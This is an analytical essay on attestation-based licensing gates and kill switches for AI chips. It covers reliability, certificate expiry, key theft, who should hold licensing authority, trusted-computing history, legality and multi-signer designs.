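Attestation can also fail for ordinary reasons. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide lists missing reference files, wrong settings and network errors, among others. If a GPU's own certificate has expired, the guide advises the user to find a replacement. Changes to the services that attestation relies on can also break it. According to *Releases*, Nvidia's page about its certificate-status service, an update on August 5, 2025 was incompatible with older client software, and Nvidia planned to start requiring access keys ten days after that. If licenses had depended on that service, an owner who missed the notices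 could have been unable to renew them for a whole fleet.

The code for the gate could have faults, as start-up firmware already does. Nvidia warns that, in one protected mode, version 1.6.0 of its HGX Hopper firmware might make a GPU disappear from the host computer during start-up. In the Nvidia forum thread *DGX Spark GB10*, the owner of a small Nvidia computer reported that its GPU had stopped initializing at some point after routine updates, with a timeout in secure boot. The cause is unclear. Petrie accepts that flaws in his off-switch circuits could block legitimate use, but expects chip designers' usual testing methods to reduce the risk.

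### Expired certificates

On March 7, 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working because Oculus had forgotten to renew a certificate. The company had used the certificate to sign one file in the software on the owner's PC, according to Sophos News' *Rift keels over after Oculus forgets to renew security certificate* (2018). The expired certificate also blocked Oculus's normal update system, so the company could not send out a corrected file that way. Oculus released a patch about 20 hours after first acknowledging the problem and offered affected users $15 in store credit, as GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018) reported.

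Some users got their headsets running again by setting their computers' clocks back. A gate with dated licenses would have to block that trick, because smugglers would use it too. Even with Petrie's undated licenses, the attestation behind them would rely on certificates that expire.

Microsoft has handled a much larger expiry differently. Windows PCs use a set of certificates from 2011 to decide which start-up code to trust, and these began to expire in June 2026. One of them covers option ROMs, the start-up code on add-in cards such as graphics cards. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without the 2023 replacements still starts, runs programs and installs ordinary updates, but it can't receive new protections for the start-up process, so it becomes less secure over time. Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot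 de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that all four old certificates had expired by October 24 and that PCs without the new ones were still starting.

In July Microsoft suspended the replacement of Secure Boot certificates on some Windows 11 PCs because of incompatible firmware, according to Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, adds that some older PCs may be unable to install the new certificate if their manufacturers no longer supply updates. If Microsoft had made PCs stop starting when the old certificate expired, owners who couldn't install the new one would have lost working computers.

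An expired certificate can also block delivery of its replacement, as happened at Oculus. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that certificates its update service relies on will expire on May 17 and June 19, 2027, and that some versions of Windows will need manual work to stay connected. A gate that receives its licenses over a network would need a second way to receive them.

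### How rare a false failure has to be

Suppose that one healthy GPU in 10,000 wrongly fails its check each day. Nvidia has published no such rate, so the figure is only an illustration. A company with 100,000 GPUs would lose

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 GPUs a day

which it could probably cover with spares. The effect on a training job that needs 10,000 GPUs at once is worse. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is

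1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. Keeping false failures in that job down to about one a month would take a rate of one in 300,000 GPUs a day.

Large training jobs already stop often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 8.6 times a day on average. If one chip in 10,000 falsely failed attestation each day, that would add 1.6 stops a day, an increase of nearly a fifth. Developers regularly save their progress so that they can restart after a fault, and they could handle these extra stops the same way, though they would lose some time and electricity.

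Checking less often would help if the errors come from the check itself. At one wrong result per 10,000 checks, replacing daily licenses with 18-day ones would cut the job's daily risk from 63 percent to about 5 percent.

Petrie's embedded off-switches would need far more reliable parts, because a fault in any one part could spoil the chip's calculations. If a chip has 10,000 blocks, limiting the whole chip to one false failure in 10,000 days would require each block to fail no more than once in 100 million days. Designers could relax this requirement by letting the chip work around a few faulty blocks, but that would make it a little easier to unlock.

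All these figures assume that failures are independent, but an expired certificate would affect every GPU that relied on it. If all 100,000 GPUs failed together for one day in every 10,000, or about once in 27 years, the average failure rate would still be one in 10,000. Spares and saved progress would not help on that day. An authority that reported only its average error rate would therefore leave out the failures that matter most to a cloud company and its customers.

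### Giving honest owners time

A grace period lets a chip keep working for a while after a renewal fails. If technicians fixed half of the outstanding faults each day, 1 in 128 would remain after seven days, so a seven-day grace period would cut a fleet's losses from ten GPUs a day to about one every 13 days. But every diverted chip would get the same seven days. The chip would also have to keep a record across restarts that it had used them. Nvidia's virtual GPUs get a new 20-minute grace period at each start-up, which an owner trying to avoid a control could exploit by restarting repeatedly.

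Stored licenses protect against outages at the licensing authority. If renewals are spread evenly over time and nobody has spares, an outage of length *T* stops a fraction

*T* ÷ *L*

of busy chips, where *L* is the length of a license, until the outage has lasted as long as a license and all of them have stopped. With the 6.6-day license in Petrie's example, a three-day outage would stop 45 percent. If each chip had one spare license, none would stop until the outage had lasted 6.6 days. The price is that the authority would need another 6.6 days to cut off a chip it no longer approved of. For longer interruptions, Petrie suggests sending licenses by satellite or on storage devices that someone carries to the site.

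A local verifier that stores copies of Nvidia's data, like Nvidia's product for isolated sites, can keep working through an interruption. But the copies go out of date, so a chip that Nvidia revoked yesterday might still pass today. If a pass is enough to get a license, an owner that runs the verifier can also approve its own chips, a conflict of interest that doesn't arise when a hospital checks a machine it rents. The authority would have to keep the verifier in hardware that the owner could not alter, or have someone else run it.

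The most forgiving choice is to fail open, so that a chip keeps working whenever it cannot complete a check. That would prevent nearly all harm from outages, but an owner can create an outage by unplugging a cable. Stopping only the chips that complete a check and fail it would not help, because their owners would make sure that the check never finished. A gate that fails open is therefore no stronger than a reporting control. Microsoft can let PCs with expired certificates keep running because the protection is for the PC's owner, who has no reason to avoid it.

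Some failures might justify a short extension. Nvidia's attestation results already include a warning for a certificate that is on hold. An authority could likewise issue a license lasting a few days to a chip that proves its identity but reports an unexpected measurement, while it investigates. That would have suited the GPUs with repaired memory. An owner who had tampered with a chip would also get the extra days, so the authority would have to limit how often it granted them.

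### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Accidents are only part of Nvidia's objection to controls of this kind. In August 2025 the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. It came out in English and Chinese a week after Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives over possible tracking features in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The US Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act. That bill would not have required kill switches, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) noted, but Reber's argument applies directly to an attestation gate:

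1. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a GPU, and the owner cannot remove it.
2. Hostile actors could find and exploit any such control.
3. Secure systems use layers of defense so that no single weakness can shut them down, and a kill switch creates a single weakness.
4. Hospitals, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems rely on GPUs, so the damage could spread far beyond the AI industry.
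5. Governments should therefore not require kill switches, even to prevent misuse.

The first premise is true of a gate. Reber contrasts kill switches with the remote-wipe feature on a phone, which the phone's owner controls, and likens them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The parking brake comparison fits a shut-off command better than an expiring license. A license has no shut-off command for a hacker to send, but the user is just as cut off if the next license doesn't arrive. Nvidia's own virtual GPU licenses work similarly, but those customers have agreed to the condition.

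Reber's list of uses includes game consoles and casino machines, while the proposed export controls would mainly cover chips for data centers. But hospitals and public services rent computing from those data centers, so a mass failure could still affect them.

His main evidence for the second premise is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, and a system called key escrow let the government obtain the keys to read them. Reber writes that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access undermined users' trust.

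The best-known of those flaws is better evidence that a gate is unreliable than that it is unsafe. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access to it. The chip checked the data that gave the government access with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could expect to find a false value that passed after about 65,000 tries. Blaze's method let users escape surveillance, as an owner might escape a gate, but it did not let outsiders read anyone's messages.

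The CAIS Action Fund disputes the comparison between location checks and the Clipper chip. It points out that Clipper needed special hardware and gave access to private communications, while a location check needs only a software update and cannot read what a GPU is working on. It also contrasts Clipper's secret algorithms with the open process in the Chip Security Act. The reply is convincing for location checks but only partly applies to a gate. A gate need not read anyone's data either, and its designers could publish how it works, but unlike a location check, it can stop the chip.

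The third premise is the hardest to answer, and supporters of controls on AI chips accept much of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges that remote enforcement has significant downsides, including for security, and may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the danger that one state could secretly find a flaw and use it to compromise very many devices quickly. It argues that even the possibility could make some states refuse an agreement based on such devices. Ansari also describes the guarantee processor as a single point of failure. A flaw shared by every chip could do much more damage than a fault in one data center, though none of this shows that attackers would succeed.

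### The signing key that already exists

One could reply that Nvidia already has the power it warns about. Its GPUs run any firmware that carries its signature, so Nvidia, or anyone who stole its signing key, could sign a release that stopped them working. Petrie lists key theft as a risk in his 2024 proposal and adds that an employee might put a hidden weakness into genuine firmware. If customers accept these risks today, the argument goes, an equally well-protected gate should not alarm them.

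Thieves have taken signing material from Nvidia before. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and threatened to publish the stolen data unless Nvidia removed the mining limits from its RTX 30 graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. The group then released some of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* says the group reportedly took one terabyte, including hardware schematics, firmware, employee information and two certificates for signing software.

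Nvidia's stolen signing certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, so their expiry did little to contain the theft. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that researchers found malicious software carrying Nvidia's signature within days of the leak.

The theft shows that a company with strong reasons to protect its signing material can still lose some of it. It does not show that an outsider could have disabled Nvidia's chips, because these certificates were for Windows software and the news reports do not mention the loss of any key that signs GPU firmware. The thieves wanted Nvidia to lift a restriction on what its chips could do, and keys that unlock the full function of far more valuable chips would presumably attract more capable thieves.

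### What a gate would add

The reply about existing keys leaves out how an attack would reach the chips. Someone with a stolen firmware key still has to get the harmful release onto each machine. Owners decide when to update, many test a release on a few machines first, and an isolated data center may not update for years. With a gate, chips stop unless they receive authorization, so an attacker could stop them by attacking the authority without touching any data center.

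| What the attacker does | Without a gate | With a licensing gate |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the key that signs firmware | Can sign harmful firmware, but has to get it installed | The same, but installation is easier if licenses force updates |
| Steals the key that signs licenses | Not applicable | Can approve any chip; to block one, also has to reach the owner's computer |
| Destroys the license key and its backups | Not applicable | Chips stop when their licenses run out |
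| Takes the licensing service offline | Chips keep working | Chips stop if the outage outlasts their licenses |
| Finds a flaw in the gate | Not applicable | May be able to unlock chips or block approved ones |

A stolen license key would mostly help people who want chips to run, but in Petrie's 2024 design a thief could also use it to lock out a chip's owner. The chip accepts any license with a higher number than the last. A thief who had also broken into the owner's computer could give the chip a license with the highest possible number, and the chip would then reject every genuine license that followed. The designer could prevent this by limiting how far the number may jump.

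Destroying the key could do more lasting damage. In a firmware gate, the designer could recover by signing a new release with a different license key, as long as the stopped chips could still install it. The public keys in Petrie's embedded off-switches are wired permanently into the circuits, and he warns that losing all the matching private keys would disable the chips for good. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would also limit the effect of a theft.

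Splitting authority among several signers makes theft harder, but can make outages more common. Suppose there are three signers, each independently available 99 percent of the time. If all three must sign, a thief needs three keys, but the service works only 97 percent of the time. If any two are enough, a thief needs only two keys, but the service works 99.97 percent of the time. Petrie's 2024 proposal mentions a two-thirds rule of this kind. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question for joint control of training runs.

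Owners can now protect themselves by refusing a suspicious firmware release. If each license required recent firmware, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, an owner who refused such a release would lose the use of the chip. A thief with the firmware key, or a dishonest employee, would then have a much better chance of getting malicious firmware onto the whole fleet. Letting owners delay an update for a few weeks would give them time to find a bad release, but it would also give an unwilling owner time to exploit any flaw the update was meant to fix.

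## Who should hold the authority to withhold functions

An attestation gate would give whoever controls it lasting authority over chips that other people have bought. In Petrie's design, a government regulator would hold that authority. Nvidia already has this kind of authority over its virtual GPU customers, and a treaty could divide the authority among several countries. The risk to an honest owner depends largely on who holds it, because the same firmware could stop a smuggler's chips or those of a customer in a dispute with Nvidia.

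### Three powers over one chip

Running a gate takes three separate powers:

- writing the check, which only the holder of the firmware-signing key can do;
- setting the rule, such as which countries or owners qualify;
- giving or refusing permission, by signing or withholding the license for a particular chip.

Because the designer writes the firmware, it can easily end up writing the code that checks for approval, granting the approval, and setting the rule for granting it, as Nvidia does in its virtual GPU licensing. For the ready state in confidential computing, Nvidia writes the code for the check, but the customer decides when to approve the GPU. In Petrie's proposal, Nvidia would write that code, and a regulator would sign licenses under a rule set by the government.

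Suppose a university in Brazil lawfully owns a GPU that needs attestation to function fully. The US Commerce Department suspects the university of renting computing time to a blacklisted Chinese company and wants the GPU turned off. Nvidia thinks the suspicion is mistaken and wants to keep its customer, and the university wants to continue its work.

| Who can give permission | What happens to the GPU | What the losing side can still do |
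|---|---|---|
| Nobody; there is no gate | It keeps working | Commerce can try to bar the university from buying more US technology |
| Nvidia | It keeps working, unless Commerce can legally order Nvidia to refuse | Commerce can seek such a power from Congress |
| Commerce | It stops when its license runs out | The university can appeal, if the law provides for appeals |
| The university, through an override | It keeps working | The same as with no gate |
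| Any two of Nvidia, Commerce and Brazil's government | It keeps working if Nvidia and Brazil both sign | Commerce can try to persuade one of them |
| All three of them together | It stops when its license runs out | The university can try to persuade Commerce |

Suppose instead that the university bought the GPU secondhand and Nvidia wants a fee before it will let the GPU run. Commerce has no objection to the university. The GPU stops if Nvidia signs the licenses but works if Commerce signs them. Giving the key to the regulator therefore protects owners from the designer's commercial interests, but it also lets the government disable a GPU because it suspects the owner.

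Even without the license key, Nvidia could sign firmware that accepts a different key or requires no license, so Commerce's control would last only as long as Nvidia cooperated or the law made it cooperate. Commerce can also put legal pressure on Nvidia because it is an American company, so the university in Brazil may see little difference between Nvidia holding the key and the US government holding it.

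### Ross Anderson and the security chip in the PC

Computer scientists had a similar argument about ordinary PCs in the early 2000s. The Trusted Computing Group, an alliance that included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, was promoting a security chip for the motherboard. The chip recorded hashes of the software a PC loaded at startup. It could withhold the key to an encrypted file if the hashes had changed, and it could help prove to an outside party what software the PC was running.

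Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, argued that this would take control of the PC away from its owner. Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A software company can set conditions for opening the files its programs create.
2. With the new hardware, the company can make sure that a PC obeys those conditions.
3. The owner may switch the hardware off, but then the protected files and services stop working.
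4. As more files and services come to depend on the hardware, switching it off becomes too costly.
5. Whoever runs the system therefore gains great power over owners who never agreed to give it up.

Anderson gave the example of a law firm that holds protected documents from a thousand clients. To move to a rival word processor, the firm would need a signed certificate from each client, so it would probably stay with Microsoft and pay more. Anderson also saw a military use. He imagined a future US president with one button that launched missiles at China and another that turned off China's PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. When he described this at a meeting in Berlin, an audience member asked about the button for Europe.

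In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM*, Safford (2002), a researcher at IBM, responded to an earlier version of Anderson's text. He wrote that the security chip "does not and cannot control execution" and only answered requests from the PC. He found no list of banned software in the specification, and an owner could disable the chip or, on IBM's machines, unplug it. The chip was meant to protect the owner's keys and data from viruses and intruders, not to resist the owner.

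Safford was right about the chip as it was at the time, and by August 2003 Anderson was describing it as a passive monitor. But Anderson was mostly worried about what companies would build around it, a concern Safford dismissed as speculation. Anderson suggested that by 2008 users might find the consequences of switching the system off intolerable. Most PC users never faced that problem, partly because Microsoft never released most of its planned design.

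None of Safford's defenses would apply to an attestation gate on an AI chip. The gate's purpose is to control whether the chip works, the owner must not be able to remove it, and its designers would have to secure it against the owner. Anderson's fifth step was a forecast about PCs, but it nearly describes Petrie's proposal.

### Seth Schoen's owner override

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, looked for a compromise. In *Trusted Computing*, its staff technologist Schoen (2003) accepted most of the new hardware but objected to attestation to outsiders. He noted that some banks at the time told customers to use Microsoft's browser. Customers with other browsers got in anyway by setting those browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. With attestation, a bank could have detected this and shut those customers out.

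Schoen proposed an "Owner Override", which would let an owner sitting at the computer make it produce a false report describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so reports would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. A company could still check its employees' computers, because the company would own them. Schoen admitted that the override would make some uses of attestation impossible, such as catching cheats in games or safely sending work to the computer of a stranger one distrusts.

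Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, welcomed the idea of an owner override in *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), a post on his blog Freedom to Tinker. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies had so far resisted it.

Unlimited Freedom's blog post *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) compared the override to fixing the problems of digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. If owners could lie, it argued, the companies might as well leave attestation out. The post also defended attestation as a voluntary bargain, since people could decline a service that required it and some services would exist only because of it. Schoen answered that owners would face heavy pressure to accept. That December, in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) warned Intel that even hardware that owners had to switch on themselves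 could reduce their choice and control.

Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, objected that companies could still lock out rival programs in other ways, for example with a secret that only their own program could read. The override would also ruin every service that had to guard against dishonest users, and using it might break copyright law in some cases. Bechtold suggested a legal rule instead. Reports would always be truthful, but the law would let a company reject a computer only for security reasons, not because its owner used a competitor's software. He recognized that companies might pass off commercial motives as security concerns, and he was unsure which approach was better.

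### What an override would do to a gate

On an AI chip, an override would work against a regulator in the same way as against the bank. Suppose a regulator signs licenses only for GPUs running approved firmware. An owner whose GPU runs something else could use the override to make it report the approved version. The regulator would receive the same report from honest and dishonest owners and could not use it to tell them apart.

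Schoen's version would not defeat every gate, because it let owners lie about their software but not about which computer they had. If Commerce refused a license because a GPU's identity number was on a list of stolen chips, a false software report would not help the owner. The owner would need a stronger override that made the firmware ignore the missing license, and a chip with that override would have no gate.

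An override would also harm people who rent GPUs, because the cloud company is the owner. The company could send a hospital a false attestation report and then read the hospital's patient records.

A weaker safeguard would be to always let small clusters run without permission. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The university in Brazil could then keep running small models during its dispute with Commerce, though it might lose a large experiment. A smuggler would get the same allowance, so the authority would have to keep it small.

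### Resale, repair and rival products

A gate could also restrict an owner's ability to resell a chip. If each license depends on a register of owners, the authority must accept the transfer before a secondhand buyer can get a license. An authority that was slow or charged a fee would lower the price of used chips. If the register were run by the designer, the designer could refuse all transfers and so sell more new chips.

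Control over resale would also make it easier to charge different customers different prices. Suppose Nvidia sold the same GPU to companies for $30,000 and to universities for $15,000. Without a gate, a broker could buy GPUs through a university and resell them to companies for $25,000. With licenses tied to the registered owner, the resold GPUs would stop working, so Nvidia could maintain both prices. Universities might well benefit, but this use of the gate would have nothing to do with security.

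Companies have used similar checks for decades. Anderson described chips in printer cartridges, phone batteries and PlayStation memory cards that let a device reject another company's product. When he wrote, the printer maker Lexmark had just won a court order against a company whose chips let rival cartridges work in Lexmark printers. An appeals court overturned that order in 2004. In 2017 the US Supreme Court ruled in another Lexmark case that selling a cartridge ends the seller's patent rights over it. These rulings limit how a seller can use copyright and patent law after a sale, but they do not stop it from building a lock into the product.

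Independent repair shops would have trouble with any repair that changed what the chip measures. Nvidia's own memory repair made some GPUs fail attestation until Nvidia updated its driver, and an outside shop cannot issue such an update. Either the designer would have to publish reference measurements for common repairs, or owners would have to use shops the designer had approved.

Support for a chip eventually ends, but some owners will want to keep using it. The simplest way to end the attestation requirement would be to release a final version of the firmware without the check. Diverted chips could run that version too, so the authority would have to wait until the whole generation no longer mattered. If the designer went bankrupt before then, someone else would have to keep signing licenses or its customers' chips would stop working. This risk is greater for a young chip company than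 for Nvidia. A regulator could keep the chips running if it held the license key, but it could not fix the firmware without the designer's signing key and source code.

Open-source drivers could keep working with a gate in the firmware, because a driver only has to pass messages along. They would be at risk if the gate also required approved software on the host computer. Anderson foresaw this problem for Linux. Anyone would still be free to change the code, but the changed version would lack the certificate it needed to work with protected files and services. Under such a gate, the Nouveau developers would have needed permission for their own driver as well as Nvidia's signed firmware.

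### Whether disabling a sold chip is lawful

No US court appears to have ruled on a gate of this kind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer misuse, makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by sending it a command. "Damage" includes making a system unavailable, and the law can cover computers abroad if their use affects US commerce. The Act could therefore apply to a shutdown command sent to a GPU whose owner never agreed to one.

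An expiring license is easier to defend, because nobody sends the chip anything. If the buyer knew about the condition and accepted it, the designer can argue that the buyer authorized the loss of function. The argument is weaker if the designer adds the condition later, in an update that owners install to fix a security flaw. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed another part of the Act by asking whether a person was entitled to enter a given part of a computer at all. But the case concerned obtaining information, so it does not settle when a designer may stop a machine from working.

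The Act exempts lawfully authorized activity by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. This exemption could protect officials with a proper legal basis for disabling a chip, but would not clearly protect a company acting on its own. The Act also rules out civil suits under it for the negligent design of hardware or firmware, so an owner whose healthy GPU stopped because of a fault in the gate would probably have to rely on the sales contract.

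Export law gives the designer a better argument when the chip has been diverted. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, nobody may use, sell or service an item they know was exported illegally. If Nvidia knew that a GPU had gone illegally to China, signing another license for it might count as servicing it, so Nvidia might be legally required to refuse.

The university in Brazil has a much stronger position, because it bought its GPU lawfully and may be using it as agreed. Export law allows US officials to search for and seize goods in some circumstances, but it contains no explicit provision for disabling them remotely. Commerce would have a stronger legal case if it had made the gate a condition of the original export license and the university had accepted it. Brazil's laws on computer misuse and property could still apply.

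### China's reaction to the H20

Anderson's question about the second button became practical in 2025. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology was ready for use. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had either feature, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

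In September 2025 Chinese officials went further and reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. By November they had reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centers.

China also wants its own chip industry to grow, which gave it another reason for these steps. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* summarizes a December 2026 commentary by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. According to the commentary, China wants to remove Nvidia from its market in the long run but secure Nvidia's chips for now. Fear of remote shut-off and a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers would each lead to much the same policy, so the measures do not show how strong the fear is.

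### Whether a gate would push buyers to rival chips

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 percent, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. Mills attributes the change to export controls, which kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Nvidia was not selling AI chips with a gate in those years, so the decline is not evidence that gates drive customers away. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts predict that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Global Times is a state newspaper, and the Chinese government would like American officials to believe this.

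Other evidence suggests that many Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's products. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. These buyers accepted high legal risks, but their chips did not need a license to keep running. Nobody has yet offered customers a choice between a better chip that needs a license and a worse one that doesn't, so it is unknown how much the license requirement would affect their choice.

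Buyers elsewhere have fewer alternatives. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative can push users toward suppliers outside Western rules. Gomes still favors attestation on chips, provided that an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees it, so that foreign governments and companies do not control it alone.

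A gate could also allow sales that governments now forbid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied countries build location checks, remote shut-off and limits on links between chips into the chips they make. They could then sell chips with limited links to countries that cannot buy normal ones. A buyer in such a country would choose between a restricted American chip, a smuggled one and a local one. The gate would appeal much less to buyers in Brazil or Germany who can already get the unrestricted version.

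### License keys in a regulator's hands

Giving the license key to a regulator would remove the designer's easiest way to use the gate for profit, because Nvidia could no longer withhold a license to collect a fee or block a resale. The regulator would also be subject to public law, which gives owners more ways to challenge its decisions than they usually have against a company.

A government could abuse this authority to cut off a newspaper, a political opponent or a foreign company during a trade dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that licenses for individual devices give a government substantially more power over users. It considers a region lock less open to abuse. Whoever runs the landmark servers can decide where chips work, but cannot single out one owner's chip among others in the same place. A region lock would protect the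 university in Brazil from an individual ban, but not from a decision to exclude the whole country.

### Two signatures out of three

Several parties could share the license key's power by signing with separate keys. Petrie and Aarne give the steps for firmware updates, and a chip could check licenses in the same way:

1. The chip computes the hash of the license.
2. It takes the first signature and ignores it if the signer is not on the approved list.
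3. It also ignores the signature if it has already counted one from the same signer.
4. Otherwise, it checks the signature against that signer's public key and counts it if it is valid.
5. It repeats this for the other signatures and accepts the license as soon as the count reaches the required number.

Without the third step, one signer could approve a license alone by signing it twice.

Suppose Commerce, Brazil's government and an international body each hold a key, and a license needs two signatures. If Commerce refuses to sign for the university's GPU, the GPU keeps working as long as Brazil and the international body both sign. If the international body also refuses, the GPU has only one signature and stops when its current license runs out. The same happens if the international body is offline, because the chip receives no signature from it in either case.

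In general, if a license needs *k* signatures out of *n*, stopping a chip takes

*n* − *k* + 1

refusals. With three signers there are eight possible combinations of decisions, and the choice of *k* determines how many of them let the chip work.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chip | Combinations in which it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 7 of 8 | One signer can keep diverted chips running |
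| 2 of 3 | 2 | 4 of 8 | Two signers can act together against the third |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 of 8 | One signer can stop every chip |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough. Chips would then stop only if all of those states refused to license them, which protects owners well. But giving China one of the licensing keys would defeat an export control aimed at China, because China could license the smuggled chips itself. Even requiring licenses from two of three states would weaken the control if Washington could not count on one of the other signers. Shared keys therefore fit poorly with a rule that one country imposes on another, though they suit a treaty between countries that restrict one another equally.

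The signers would also have to agree on firmware updates, since whoever can change the firmware can change the number of signatures it requires. Aarne and Petrie's basic plan requires every major participant to sign each update, which would expire after, for example, three months. If negotiations failed, all the chips would lock. A state that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's.

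To prevent this, a majority could have the power to extend the current version. But two of three states could then make demands of the third by refusing an extension. If a single state could extend the old version, it might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly follow the old ones in some of its data centers. Attestation would reveal the old firmware on any chip that responded, but the state could claim that the missing chips were lost. The signers could keep their keys in secure devices that number every signature, which might stop anyone from secretly approving two versions at once. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

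### Open designs and public logs

Shared keys are little use if the chip contains a hidden way around them. Schoen warned in 2003 that a manufacturer could secretly build security hardware that did not follow its published specification. Owners and foreign governments would need to inspect both the design and the finished chips.

Parts of an open design already exist in OpenTitan and Caliptra, two public designs for a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra. Such projects would make it easier to check how a chip verifies signatures, but a published design can still contain a hidden weakness. Cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival countries develop the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another.

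They also propose testing a random sample of finished chips. A sample of even one chip in 1,000 would probably include some from a large altered batch, but the alteration may be hard to recognize among billions of transistors.

If two blocs could not agree on one design, each could build its own processor, and the chip would work only if both processors gave the same answer. This might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc build the only processor for the other bloc's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the license check could let the builder shut those chips down.

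Public logs could expose some abuses. If a chip accepted only licenses and firmware recorded in a log that nobody could alter, an authority could not secretly approve a special version for a favored customer. The log could contain hashes instead of names to protect owners' privacy. For 100,000 chips with 18-day licenses, the log would gain about two million entries a year, which a small database could hold.

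Refusals are harder to record than approvals. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove a signer approved an update by showing the signature, but proving that the signer did not approve one would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. A withheld license leaves nothing to show. The authority would have to publish its refusals and its reasons, and only a law or a treaty could make it do so.

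### Limits on the grounds for refusal

Bechtold's proposal from 2003 could be a model for such a law. The authority would receive truthful reports but could refuse a license only on listed grounds, such as diversion or altered firmware. Buying the chip secondhand, repairing it elsewhere or using a rival's software would not be grounds for refusal. The weakness Bechtold saw would remain, since an official or a company could describe almost any motive as a security concern. A court would need access to the evidence, some of which might be secret in an export case.

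Ideally, the chip itself would reject unfair rules, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define unfairness precisely enough for firmware. They describe a simpler protection that lets rules be loosened over time but never tightened. Letting owners decline updates has nearly the same effect, because few would install an update that tightened the rules. But the authority then could not respond to a new danger or force owners to correct a flaw.

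A right of appeal would help the university most if the GPU kept working until the appeal was decided. The authority could keep issuing short-term licenses during that time, as long as the university let an inspector see the machine and check its signature. A smuggler could ask for the same licenses, but would have to show an inspector a GPU that was supposed to be in another country.
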